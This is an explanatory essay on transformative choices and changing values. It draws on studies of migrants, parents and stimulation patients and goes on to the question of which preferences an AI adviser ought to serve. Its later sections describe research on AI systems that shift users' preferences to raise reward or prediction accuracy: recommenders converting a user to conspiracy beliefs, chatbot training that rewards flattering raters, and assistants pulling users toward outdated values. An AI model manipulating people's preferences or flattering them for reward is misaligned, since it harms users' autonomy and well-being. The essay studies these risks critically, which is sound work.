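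Researchers also disagree about how often stimulation changes personality. *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders* (Cyron, 2016) traces reports of mental side effects back to 1995, when one of the first patients had temporary confusion and hallucinations. Later studies of psychiatric effects had ambiguous results, and problems were less severe in large groups of patients at experienced centres. Researchers often attribute the problems to short-lived effects. Part of the difficulty is measuring complex changes in personality, and *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2016) is about the search for reliable ways to do so.

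Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, question whether such changes are always bad. Stimulation can change how a patient understands himself, along with his values, habits and social roles, without literally turning him into someone else. Divorce or the death of a partner can change him in these ways too. They think the important question is whether patients find the change disruptive or liberating, and suggest that it may be liberating for someone with a severe psychiatric disorder.

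That question is sensible for a patient whose judgement is intact, but it would have been a poor guide for the Dutch man during his mania, when he might have found almost anything liberating. Patients also have less control over stimulation than over most treatments, because they can stop taking a pill but largely depend on a doctor to change the device's settings. But by changing the settings, a doctor can ask the patient the same question in both states, which nobody can do with a new parent or with an upload whose brain no longer exists.

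## How far changes in values can be predicted, with and without AI

The Dutch patient's doctors could ask him what he wanted both when the stimulation was on and when it was off. Psychologists can do something similar by asking people about their values around the time of a major change and again months or years later.

### Police recruits, students and migrants

*Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, 2014) examines whether people choose a new life that already suits their values or acquire suitable values once they are in it. The study followed people who had just joined the police, started university or emigrated. It used a questionnaire to measure how much each of ten broad values mattered to a person compared with the others. The values included conformity, power and self-direction, which means independence in thought and action.

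The police recruits already had values that suited the job when they started, and the researchers found no sign that training strengthened them. This is a problem for Pettigrew's example of Aneri, who expects police work to make her value conformity more. Bardi and colleagues suggest that such changes may take longer to appear, and that an officer who values independence can pursue it in her spare time. Unlike most recruits, Aneri also has values that don't suit the job, so they have more room to change.

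Over three years at an English university, 131 psychology students and 65 business students changed little on the values that best distinguish students of the two subjects. From the beginning, the psychology students cared more about other people's welfare and less about power than the business students did. Applicants to the two courses already differed in the same way eight to eleven months before they were due to start.

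The migrants changed more. The researchers recruited 418 Poles within three months of their arrival in Britain and analysed the answers of the 151 who stayed and completed all three surveys over the next 18 months. Self-direction and power each became more important to them by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to above about 62% of it.

These changes would have been hard to predict from the values of the new country alone, and a good forecast would have had to start from the migrants' own values. The migrants' values became more British overall, and a statistical measure of the difference between the two groups fell from 0.31 to 0.16. But the migrants arrived valuing self-direction about as much as Britons did, then came to value it more. People in Britain care less about power than people in Poland, but these migrants arrived caring even less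 about it than Britons and became more British by caring more.

The researchers didn't follow a similar group of Poles who stayed at home, so some of the change might have happened without the move. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies and found that this is a serious possibility. Emigration was associated with changes of about 0.2 standard deviations in three broad groups of values, while studies that tracked only the passing of time found changes of about 0.3 to 0.5. The studies covered different people and periods, so this doesn't show that emigration changes people less than getting older does. But we can't credit a change to an event just because it came afterwards. The average change across all events was 0.33, but the results varied so much that Pop and David advise against treating it as a general effect.

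Most people's values are also fairly stable. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 young adults three times, at four-year intervals. The correlation between how people ranked on a value at one survey and at the next averaged 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank. The simplest forecast, that people will keep their current values, is therefore quite a good one, and it is the baseline that any more sophisticated method has to beat.

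### New parents

There is less evidence about how parenthood changes values. Pop and David included the birth of a child among the events they looked for but report no separate effect for it. Sociotype's *How Your Values Change Over a Lifetime* describes a study by Lönnqvist and colleagues that followed Finnish couples from early pregnancy until three months after the birth. The mothers came to care more about security and conformity, especially those who had highly valued independence and excitement. But exhausted parents of a three-month-old may care about security for reasons that soon pass.

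Some effects do seem to fade. In *Personal Life Events and the Stability of Preferences*, Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) measured attitudes to risk, patience and concern for others in 4,282 Dutch adults, using both self-ratings and tasks in which participants could win real money. Attitudes to risk are part of a person's utilities, as they were for the two walkers who disagreed about the umbrella. People who had recently had their first child took more risks in only one of the two paid risk tasks, and they didn't rate themselves as more willing to take risks. They rated themselves as more patient but didn't act more patiently when money was at stake. Their concern for others was no different. The effects appeared almost entirely among people whose child had been born within the past year.

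Earlier studies in Germany and Australia, based on self-ratings, found that new parents became temporarily less willing to take risks. Researchers therefore don't yet agree on which way parenthood changes attitudes to risk, or by how much.

According to the University of Oldenburg's *Does the birth of a child change parents' environmental concerns*, university-educated parents were more concerned about protecting the environment and the climate when their children were of primary school age than before they had children.

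The direction in which a parent's values change can depend on circumstances unrelated to the parent. Australia introduced paid parental leave in 2011. Bargain, Le Vot and Hérault (2026), in *Parental Leave Policy and Gender Attitudes*, found that before the reform, women's views on gender roles became more traditional after childbirth. Mothers with access to the scheme became more egalitarian instead, and they also worked more after the birth. A prediction based on earlier mothers would have got the direction wrong, however much data it used.

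These results don't rule out large changes in what parents want. The questionnaires measure broad values such as security, and a father might give the same answers as he did before his daughter was born while caring more about her than about anything else. That attachment may be the change that matters most to someone deciding whether to have a child.

### Happiness after a coin toss

People choose whether to emigrate or have children, so those who do may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect how things turn out. An experiment can avoid this problem if chance influences the choice. *Heads or Tails* (2020), by the economist Steven Levitt, describes such an experiment. Levitt set up a website for people struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. Each of them tossed a virtual coin to help decide whether to make the change, and Levitt surveyed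 them two and six months later. He collected 22,511 usable coin tosses.

Many people followed the result of their coin toss. After two months, those whose toss came up for a change were 24.9 percentage points more likely to have made one. For important decisions, such as those about jobs and relationships, the difference was 11.1 points.

Levitt estimates that making an important change raised people's happiness six months later by 2.15 points on a ten-point scale. The margin of error is wide, with a 95% range of about 0.9 to 3.4. To get this figure, he compared everyone whom the coin had told to change with everyone whom it hadn't, whatever they went on to do. His results imply that the first group was about 0.241 points happier on average. It was also 11.2 percentage points more likely to have made the change by then. If the coin affected happiness only by affecting what people did, the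 extra people who changed must account for the whole difference:

0.241 / 0.112 ≈ 2.15

The estimate therefore applies only to people so undecided that a coin toss could sway them. Most had heard of the experiment through Levitt's *Freakonomics* blog and podcast, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. That may be true of this group, but it doesn't follow that someone who clearly prefers her present life should give it up.

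Levitt also asked people whether they had made the right decision. Two months after the coin toss, making an important change had clearly raised their approval of the decision but had no clear effect on their happiness. Across all the decisions, happiness and approval were only weakly correlated (0.18).

His measures don't show what people valued. Someone who left her partner and became happier may have got more of what she already wanted, or she may have come to want different things. The experiment also provides very little evidence about parenthood. The estimates from the 415 tosses on whether to have a child are too imprecise to use, and nobody who conceived because of the coin would normally have had a baby by the six-month survey.

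Other studies of happiness have the same limitation. Villiger's earlier paper *Rational transformative decision-making* cites surveys that followed people in Britain and Germany for years and found that parents' life satisfaction fell below its previous level by the time a child was two or three, and stayed there. In the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Lönnqvist et al. (2015)*, the average happiness score of 85 people who moved from Russia to Finland rose from 2.80 about a year before the move to 3.54 about three years after it. We can't infer from these results that the migrants had adopted Finnish values or that the parents regretted their choice, since a parent can be less satisfied than before and still prefer her life with her child to any life without one.

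### When the change alters the yardstick

Even with random assignment, comparing how people rate their own lives can mislead if the treatment changes their values. Suppose researchers choose 200 people with the same values as Mira and give the enhancement to 100 of them at random. A year later, the enhanced people value their lives at 9 and the others value theirs at 6. Even if all the numbers are on the same scale, the apparent benefit of 3 points is misleading. By the values all 200 people started with, an enhanced life is worth 3 and an ordinary life is worth 6, so by those values the enhancement made things worse by 3 points.

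The random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, but the enhancement then changed the standard by which one group judged its life. *Transformative Treatments*, by Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy, examines the problems that such changes create for experiments. In this example, the researchers could get both rows of Mira's table by asking everyone to score both lives at the start and again at the end, but they couldn't learn from the experiment which row to use.

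An average can also stay almost the same while individuals change in opposite directions. *An exploratory analysis of changes in work values among nurses before and after pregnancy* (2026) compares what 199 nurses wanted from work before their first pregnancy and at the time of the survey. The average importance of "extrinsic" work values differed by only 0.02 standard deviations, yet only 67 nurses had the same score both times. Of the rest, 58 changed in one direction and 74 in the other, though which group came to value these things more depends on how one reads the direction of subtraction.

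The paper lists the 58 as increases, but either way about two-thirds of the group changed, even though the average change was tiny. Some of these differences were probably noise, since people rarely answer a questionnaire identically twice. Even so, many nurses changed, though a nurse who relied on the average would have expected to stay the same.

### Villiger's case against AI prediction

An AI system might predict changes in values better than an average does by finding out which kinds of people change in which ways. Villiger thinks this still wouldn't make transformative choices rational. He assumes an AI that draws the correct conclusions from whatever data exist, and a user who can roughly judge how accurate it is, so his argument doesn't rely on the faults of current systems. Such an AI would help with ordinary choices. If the walker checked an AI weather forecast, for example, she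 would carry her umbrella on fewer dry days and get wet less often. Villiger argues that for transformative choices, the necessary data don't exist.

He distinguishes predicting probabilities from predicting values. A system that learns from court records can estimate the probability that a prisoner will reoffend, and a probability of 0.3 means the same thing for every prisoner. Utilities can't be compared this way because each person's scale has its own zero and unit. To use another person's utilities, Mira would need two points where her scale matches theirs.

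Suppose Olga has had the enhancement and values her new life at 80 on her own scale. Mira somehow knows that losing a job would be equally bad for both of them, and that it scores 20 on Olga's scale and 3 on her own. She also knows that winning a certain prize would be equally good for both, and that it scores 60 on Olga's scale and 7 on hers. A gap of 40 points for Olga therefore equals a gap of 4 for Mira, which gives:

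value on Mira's scale = 0.1 × value on Olga's scale + 1

Olga's 80 becomes a 9. But Mira has no obvious way to find out that losing a job would be equally bad for both of them, and Villiger doubts that such fixed points exist.

A simpler method is to ask people how much they like their new lives, on a seven-point scale from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked". Villiger points out that the steps may not be equal, that people may understand the words differently, and that liking something is only part of valuing it. These problems are good reasons to distrust precise figures, but he accepts that people can choose rationally with approximate information. In the earlier calculation, Mira needed to know only whether her chance of valuing the enhanced life at 9 was above 5/8. Rough ratings might be enough to tell her, as they were for visitors to the Mystery Closet.

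The AI could instead predict preferences from behaviour rather than predict values, as Netflix does when it recommends films. But Netflix can learn from what people choose because they have a fair idea of what they like. If people choosing whether to become parents don't know which option is better for them, the AI can't learn it from their choices. This is a convincing objection to learning from choices alone, but an AI could still learn from what people say about their lives afterwards.

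### Other people's values or one's own

Villiger's main argument concerns a tool that bioethicists have proposed for patients who can't make decisions for themselves. The original version, a patient preference predictor, would use the choices of similar people to estimate what a patient would choose. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version that would also use the patient's own emails, blog posts and social media. If it worked for major medical decisions, which are often transformative, it might work for other transformative choices too.

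Villiger replies that personal data can't predict anything without a generalisation. Suppose the tool detects that a woman watches a lot of videos of babies. This is evidence that she would value being a parent only if people who watch such videos tend to value it. The prediction still depends on facts about other people, and her data only place her in a narrower group.

The generalisation could come from her own life instead. If she has always chosen vanilla ice cream over strawberry, she will probably do so again. But she has never made a choice like becoming a parent. The tool might find that she usually ends up valuing the things she writes about most warmly, and then check how warmly she writes about parenthood. But that pattern comes from her choices about other things, and Villiger sees no reason why it should hold for an experience whose value she can't yet know.

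He concludes that AI predictions involve a dilemma, because they rest either on other people's values about the new life or on the person's own values about something else. He also asks how she should decide if the two kinds of evidence conflict.

The dilemma is real, but it applies to nearly every prediction about a person. A doctor who prescribes a new drug relies on how it affected other patients, or on how this patient responded to different drugs, and the prediction can still be useful. On Villiger's own account, a rational choice requires justified beliefs about how much value each outcome would yield, but those beliefs need not come from the chooser's own experience. Paul would say that relying on such evidence makes the choice less authentic, which is different from making it irrational.

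Conflicting evidence isn't a special problem either, because Mira can combine it. Suppose people like her have a 3/4 chance of valuing the enhanced life at 9 and a 1/4 chance of valuing it at 1. The AI then searches her diaries. It finds that she wrote without enthusiasm before 40% of the changes she later valued highly and before 70% of those she didn't. She has written about the enhancement without enthusiasm. If the pattern applies here, her credence in a 9 should become:

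(3/4 × 0.4) / (3/4 × 0.4 + 1/4 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.475 ≈ 0.63

The expected value of the enhanced life falls from 7 to about 6.05, barely above the 6 she gives to staying as she is. If Villiger is right that the pattern wouldn't carry over to a new kind of experience, the diaries give her no evidence and her credence stays at 3/4. She doesn't have to choose between the two sources in either case.

Predictions based on similar people are weak when the group is too small or too varied, as the nurses' answers suggest, or when circumstances have changed, as they did for Australian mothers. The first person to have a radical enhancement would have no similar people to learn from. Villiger's argument is strongest in that case, because better software can't make up for experiences that nobody has had.

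### Imitations and copies

Villiger distinguishes the problem of predicting values from the problem that people can feel alienated from the person they would become. One proposed remedy for this alienation is a digital twin, a language model trained further on one person's data to answer as she would. In theory, developers could then alter the twin to reflect the effects of parenthood, and she could get to know her future self by talking to it.

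Villiger doubts that this would work. Accurate twins are far from feasible, and how parenthood changes someone depends partly on the child. The twin would also only imitate a person who had become a parent, and he sees no reason why talking to it should help more than talking to an actual parent who used to be much like her. He notes that even the developers of Future You, a chat platform for exploring one's possible futures, stress that it doesn't accurately predict anyone's future self.

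A twin could imitate someone's present answers very well and still predict her later ones badly. If a language model answered a survey exactly as Mira would today, that would show it could predict the first row of her table. To test it on the second row, researchers would have to record its predictions for many people before a major change and compare them with what those people valued afterwards.

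The predictions would also have to beat some simple alternatives. One is to predict that nobody will change, which Vecchione and colleagues' results suggest would be hard to beat for most people. Another is to predict that everyone will change by the average amount. A third is to use each person's own forecast, which may be easier to beat. Before the coin toss, Levitt asked people how likely they were to make the change they were considering. Among those who were certain they would but whose coin came up against it, fewer than half had made the change two months later. People may be no better at predicting what they will want.

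A copy of Mira's mind that went through the enhancement should be better evidence of how it would change her than a digital twin that only imitates her, though this is an inference about a technology that doesn't exist. Developers would have to decide how to alter the twin, and they could base that decision only on theories or on data about other people. Talking to the twin might make this information more vivid, but it would add no new evidence about Mira. An accurate copy of her brain would respond to the enhancement for the same reasons she would, so it could provide evidence even if nobody else had ever had the enhancement, or if Mira belonged to a group that responds unusually.

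The copy might also help with the missing scale, because Mira could ask a changed self before she decides. It could tell her whether its desire for the enhanced life had grown by twice the gap she now sees between the two lives, as in the earlier example, or by only half that gap.

But the copy would judge the enhancement by its changed values, which might also affect how it remembered the old ones. If the enhancement made people content with anything, the copy would be content too, and its approval would be no better evidence than the approval of the clinic's other customers. Mira would learn more by asking the copy what it had lost, whether it still cared about her friends and what it now understood that she didn't. If the copy was conscious, she would also have put someone else through an irreversible change to find out.

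### What a forecast could settle for Mira

Villiger's last argument is that even if an AI could predict exactly how Mira would value each life, the prediction wouldn't determine which choice is rational, because how much weight to give present and future preferences is a normative question. In Pettigrew's averaging rule, *w* is the weight Mira gives to her present self.

The rule shows that Villiger is mostly right, but not always. Mira now values staying as she is at 6 and the enhanced life at 3. The result depends on what she learns about how her later self would value the enhanced life:

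| What Mira learns | Accepting scores | She should accept if |
|---|---|---|
| There is a 3/4 chance of a 9 and a 1/4 chance of a 1 | 7 − 4*w* | *w* is below 1/4 |
| It will be a 9 | 9 − 6*w* | *w* is below 1/2 |
| It will be a 1 | 1 + 2*w* | never |

If the AI correctly predicts a 1, Mira should decline the enhancement, however much weight she gives each of her two selves, because both would value the enhanced life at less than 6, the score for staying as she is. She estimates a 1/4 chance that a perfect forecast would settle the matter in this way.

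The AI would more likely predict a 9. That would strengthen the case for accepting, since Mira could then give her present self almost half the weight, rather than less than a quarter, and still have reason to accept. But someone with the same forecast and present values should decline if she gives her present self more than half the weight. A more accurate AI couldn't settle their disagreement, because they could agree on every prediction and still weigh their present selves differently.

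## Whose ends an AI adviser should serve

Suppose Mira tells an AI adviser to recommend whatever best serves her ends. The adviser correctly predicts that she would come to value the enhanced life at 9, and all the numbers are on the same scale. The adviser still needs a rule for deciding which of her preferences to use. In the table, *w* is again the weight on her present self.

| Rule | Declining | Accepting | Recommendation |
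|---|---|---|---|
| Her present preferences | 6 | 3 | Decline |
| Satisfaction at the time | 6 | 9 | Accept |
| Weighted average, *w* = 0.6 | 6 | 5.4 | Decline |
| Weighted average, *w* = 0.4 | 6 | 6.6 | Accept |

Mira's instruction doesn't favour any of these rules, since each is a way of serving her ends. If the adviser applies one without telling her, it has made a decision about ends that she may not notice: how much she should care about satisfying the person she would become. Suppose she consults two advisers that make identical forecasts, but one company has set *w* at 0.4 and the other at 0.6. One adviser tells her to accept and the other to decline, and she would naturally assume they disagree about the facts.

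A company may also build in a rule without meaning to, because the way it trains an adviser affects which preferences the adviser learns to satisfy.

### Preferences that an AI system can change

The standard model of an AI system acting over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Because the reward function never changes, the model suits only users whose preferences stay the same.

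Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the model to people who change. They add the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can affect θ as well as the world:

P(next state, next θ given state, θ, action)

Each reward function can score any step, just as each row of Mira's table scores both lives. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Mira's offer is ambiguous in this sense.

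Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. In each round, a recommender system can leave him alone or show him some. Showing him conspiracy theories makes him a conspiracy theorist in the next round, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state.

| Bob's state | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

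Suppose there are three rounds, each scored by Bob's preferences at the time, and Bob starts in his original state. If the system always leaves him alone, the total is 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the total will convert him. With two rounds it would leave him alone, because that totals 20 and converting him totals 0.

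Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers might give such a system:

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Result for Bob over three rounds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Convert him (100 to 30) | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Convert him (300 to 30) | Ignores everything he wanted earlier |
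| Initial reward | Those he starts with | Leave him alone (30 to −300) | Can lock in bad preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Can't help him improve on the way he would have changed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, with no influence on them allowed | Leave him alone | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
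| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Designers must choose his values |
| ParetoUD | All those he could have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Several objectives give the intuitively right answer for Bob but fail elsewhere. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, a system using initial reward will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed the present-preference rule and went by his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though every further step would score −10 under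 his new preferences. Myopic reward fails with clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later.

Looking further ahead doesn't reliably help. Carroll and colleagues consider real-time reward in a simple case with two reward functions and one irreversible change. They prove that if the changed person's long-run average reward would be higher than any she could get unchanged, a system that looks far enough ahead will always do best by changing her. Suppose Mira's scores are yearly and an adviser can pester her into accepting, but this makes her first year miserable and she scores it at −20. Over *n* years, pestering her yields −20 + 9(*n* − 1), and leaving her alone yields 6*n*. After ten years, pestering is ahead by 61 to 60. A worse first year would only delay the point at which pestering pulls ahead.

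Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they consider either leads to unwanted influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are simple and use invented numbers, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

Carroll and colleagues also show that changing the story can reverse our intuitions while the scores stay the same. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will want once she has more energy. If her two states have the same scores as Bob's, an objective that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike, so it can't both get Diana off the sofa and leave Bob alone. They accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant.

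One difference is how the new preferences arise. Exercise gives Diana energy, whereas Bob's new preferences depend on false beliefs. An adviser therefore needs to know what would change someone's preferences, as well as how that person would score the result.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, would stop the adviser from steering Mira towards the enhancement, because she currently prefers to stay as she is. It would also stop an adviser from steering an already enhanced woman back to ordinary life. This protects both women from manipulation, but it favours whatever they would have done without an adviser. It's also unclear what inaction means when someone has asked for advice, since an adviser that says nothing may leave her to accept the enhancement.

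Existing training methods may already resemble some of these objectives. Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems that learn from clicks over time to real-time reward. They liken the usual chatbot training, in which people rate answers after reading them, to final reward, because an answer can get a high rating by flattering or persuading the rater. The comparisons rely on simplifying assumptions, but if they are roughly right, an adviser could learn to favour people's later preferences without anyone deciding that it should.

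### Predictions that come true by changing people

A system that only predicts Mira's preferences may be less safe than it seems, because its predictions, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what they predict if she sees them. Sharadin, in *Predicting and Preferring*, points out that an inaccurate prediction can become accurate either because the system revises it or because the world changes to match it. Training that rewards only accuracy rewards both equally.

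Sharadin is concerned about tools that predict which treatments patients would choose. He imagines a doctor whose software, Happy Patient, predicts that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. When the patient asks for surgery, the doctor offers gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps, because the patient's choice would lower the software's accuracy score. Nobody would think that protecting the score is a good reason to change the patient's mind.

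Recommender systems can do something similar without a doctor's help. They show people more of what they predict those people will like, and repeated exposure tends to make people like things more. Villiger gives the example of a film that a Netflix user keeps pausing. The service could recommend a different kind of film or go on recommending similar ones until the user likes them.

Suppose an adviser predicts that each of 100 people will want the enhancement, and 60 of them already do, so its accuracy is 60%. If reading the prediction persuades 20 of the others, its accuracy rises to 80%, although it has learned nothing about anyone. The 20 may all be glad afterwards, but that doesn't justify persuading them, because the change itself may have made them glad, as it would at the clinic that could make anyone content.

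Sharadin objects to changing people's preferences in order to make predictions about them more accurate. He doesn't object to every effect a prediction has on the person who reads it, since any useful prediction will have some. Before developers test a medical predictor on patients, he wants them to show that it has no incentive to change patients' preferences for this purpose, but he knows of no established way to show it. A partial safeguard would be to hide the predictions from a randomly chosen group and measure accuracy only in that group. Developers would then be less likely to mistake influence for accuracy, but the predictions could still influence everyone else.

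### Pettigrew's test for nudges

Governments face the problem of later approval when they use nudges, which affect what people choose by changing how the options are presented. For example, a cafeteria might list its healthy dishes first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence and enough time to think. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that this test goes wrong when the nudge leads to a choice that changes what the person values.

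Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, looks for a better test. He compares two people who are deciding whether to adopt a child, and whose values will stay the same if they don't:

| Case | When | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | Before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | Before adopting | 120 | 128 |
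| Unhappy parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

Under the original test, a government could nudge the happy parent to adopt against his present wishes, because he will be glad later. Requiring him to approve beforehand as well would prevent this. But the unhappy parent would approve both before and after, even though he would trade a life he values at 120 for one he values at 12.

Pettigrew's revised test combines the before-and-after requirement with his averaging rule. A nudge is legitimate only if the person's weighted utilities favour it both before and after the choice. Suppose each person initially gives his present self 3/4 of the weight:

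Happy parent: 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for remaining childless

Unhappy parent: 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99, compared with 120 for remaining childless

The nudge fails the test for the unhappy parent. It passes for the happy parent, as long as he also gives enough weight to his new values once he has adopted. His result depends on how much he comes to value parenthood, which is 128 in this example. With the same weights, the nudge would fail if that value were less than 24. The test therefore needs a common scale for present and later values, as the averaging rule does.

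A nudge towards enhancement would be legitimate only if Mira gave her unenhanced self less than half the weight both before and after the enhancement. If she gave that self 3/4 of the weight, accepting would score 4.5 and declining 6, so the nudge would be illegitimate however glad she was later. This condition matters even if an adviser never makes a recommendation, because it can nudge her by describing one option first or dwelling on one risk.

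Many people have never thought about how much weight to give their later selves. Pettigrew would allow the government to nudge such a person only with strong evidence that she would choose weights that favoured the nudge if she considered the question. He doesn't think the government may choose the weights for her. On one influential account, people are autonomous if they endorse their ends after reflecting on them and on how they acquired them. A happy parent could do that even if the government had nudged him into parenthood. Pettigrew's objection is that nobody so powerful should shape people's ends, and he compares such nudges to party propaganda in schools. The objection seems to apply equally to a company whose AI adviser talks to millions of people, especially since, as Carroll and colleagues note, commercial incentives often conflict with users' well-being.

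An AI adviser can ask Mira what her weights are and which rule she accepts, whereas a government usually has to infer people's weights from statistics. Pettigrew argues that when a government and a citizen disagree about what is rational, the government should nearly always judge a nudge by the citizen's view. By the same standard, if Mira thinks only her present preferences should count, the adviser should use that rule whatever its developers believe.

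### Whose answer, and when?

Asking people works less well if their answers are unstable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated six of the comparisons over several sessions across up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to a repeated comparison about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when it involved many trade-offs. Some people seemed to consider fewer facts about the patients over time, while others' answers seemed to vary at random.

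Keswani and colleagues think AI systems should respect a real change of moral view but ignore one that comes from tiredness or inattention. An adviser can't tell which has happened from choices alone, so it should also ask for reasons, and ask more than once. If Mira has a 15% chance of giving an untypical answer on any one day, and the days are independent, most of her answers over three days would be untypical only about 6% of the time. Asking repeatedly reduces noise, but it doesn't help with a lasting change of values.

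An adviser that keeps relying on old answers can also hold people back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant has a model *M* of its user's values *V*, which it updates gradually:

new *M* = (1 − λ) × *M* + λ × *V*

At the same time, the assistant pulls the user's values towards its model by α × (*M* − *V*). Suppose a user's position on a question has moved from 0 to 1, but the assistant's model is still at 0. If λ is 0.1 and α is 0.3, the model moves to 0.1 while the assistant pulls the user back to 0.7. Tomašev and colleagues find that such strong influence can lock in values that no longer suit people's circumstances. Users may keep trusting the assistant because it agrees with them.

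They suggest that assistants should adapt as their users change. But they assume the strength of the pull instead of measuring it, and they treat people as better off when their values fit their social surroundings, which a reformer might dispute. Adapting quickly can also be a mistake. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. An assistant that followed her latest preferences would be useless for the purpose she had in mind.

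Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and propose five limits on that influence. A system should avoid putting a person's immediate wants in conflict with her deeper values, and it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. It should limit how far and how fast it changes her preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. Finally, she should endorse the outcome on reflection.

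The limit on total change is useful because many small changes could add up even if each step is limited. However, Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large the limits should be or which baseline to use, and they don't test their framework.

Requiring endorsement on reflection has a familiar problem, because the test relies on the preferences the person ends up with. Bob could endorse his conversion once he was a conspiracy theorist, so only the other limits would protect him. Mira could endorse whichever choice she made.

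A developer who told an adviser to do whatever its user would endorse on reflection would have to decide whether the user's present or later reflection counts. Mira could think carefully now and endorse declining, while an enhanced Mira could think just as carefully and endorse having accepted. Using her present reflection is a more thoughtful version of the present-preference rule, and using her later reflection is close to final reward. The instruction helps more when reflection would change her mind before she chooses, for example because she has misunderstood a risk or is panicking.

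### Whether people follow the advice

An adviser's choice of rule matters more if people act on what it tells them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

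Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The high figure for the control group suggests that some people will follow, or say they followed, almost any suggestion. In the advice groups, giving the model personal information about the participants raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The results for high-stakes advice are especially relevant to transformative choices. Luettgau and colleagues used AI models to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. More than 60% of people followed advice with high or very high stakes, and the researchers found no clear drop in the share who followed advice as the stakes rose. They didn't assign the stakes at random, and probably few if any of these people faced a choice like Mira's. Still, it would be unwise to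 assume that people will ignore an AI adviser when a decision is important.

Following the advice didn't seem to make people better off. Those who discussed their problems had slightly lower well-being for a while, and did no better in the longer term than people who had chatted about hobbies. A single conversation may be too short to make a lasting difference. A well-being score also can't measure whether the advice served a person's present ends or her later ones.

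Advice can also go wrong before any question about ends arises. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people had to identify the problem in a medical scenario and decide what to do about it. According to the University of Oxford, the trial's chatbots sometimes gave inaccurate and inconsistent information. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but even an adviser that made none would still need a rule for Mira's choice.

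### What advice about means can still do

An adviser that leaves Mira's ends to her can still serve the ends that would survive the change. Suppose she would care about her friends with or without the enhancement, and losing them would be 2 points worse than keeping them by either set of preferences. One version of the procedure has a 0.3 chance of driving them away, and an otherwise identical version has a 0.1 chance. The safer version is (0.3 − 0.1) × 2 = 0.4 points better by either set, so the adviser can recommend it. It doesn't need a common scale for the two sets, because the loss is bad by both.

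The adviser can also rule out the second clinic's cruder enhancement and recommend that Mira decline the original if it learns that she would value it at only 1 afterwards.

Much of the adviser's work would be ordinary research. Villiger thinks AI can help people find options, possible outcomes and evidence of how likely each outcome is. For Mira, this would include what enhanced people lost as well as how satisfied they are. The adviser should also tell her how many of them resembled her before they were enhanced and how reliable their reports are likely to be.

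Keeping a choice open usually serves both present and later ends. The adviser could ask whether the clinic will make the same offer next year, or whether Mira could try a temporary version. It should warn her that a trial might itself change what she wants. It should also account for any harm from waiting, which could be serious if she were ill.

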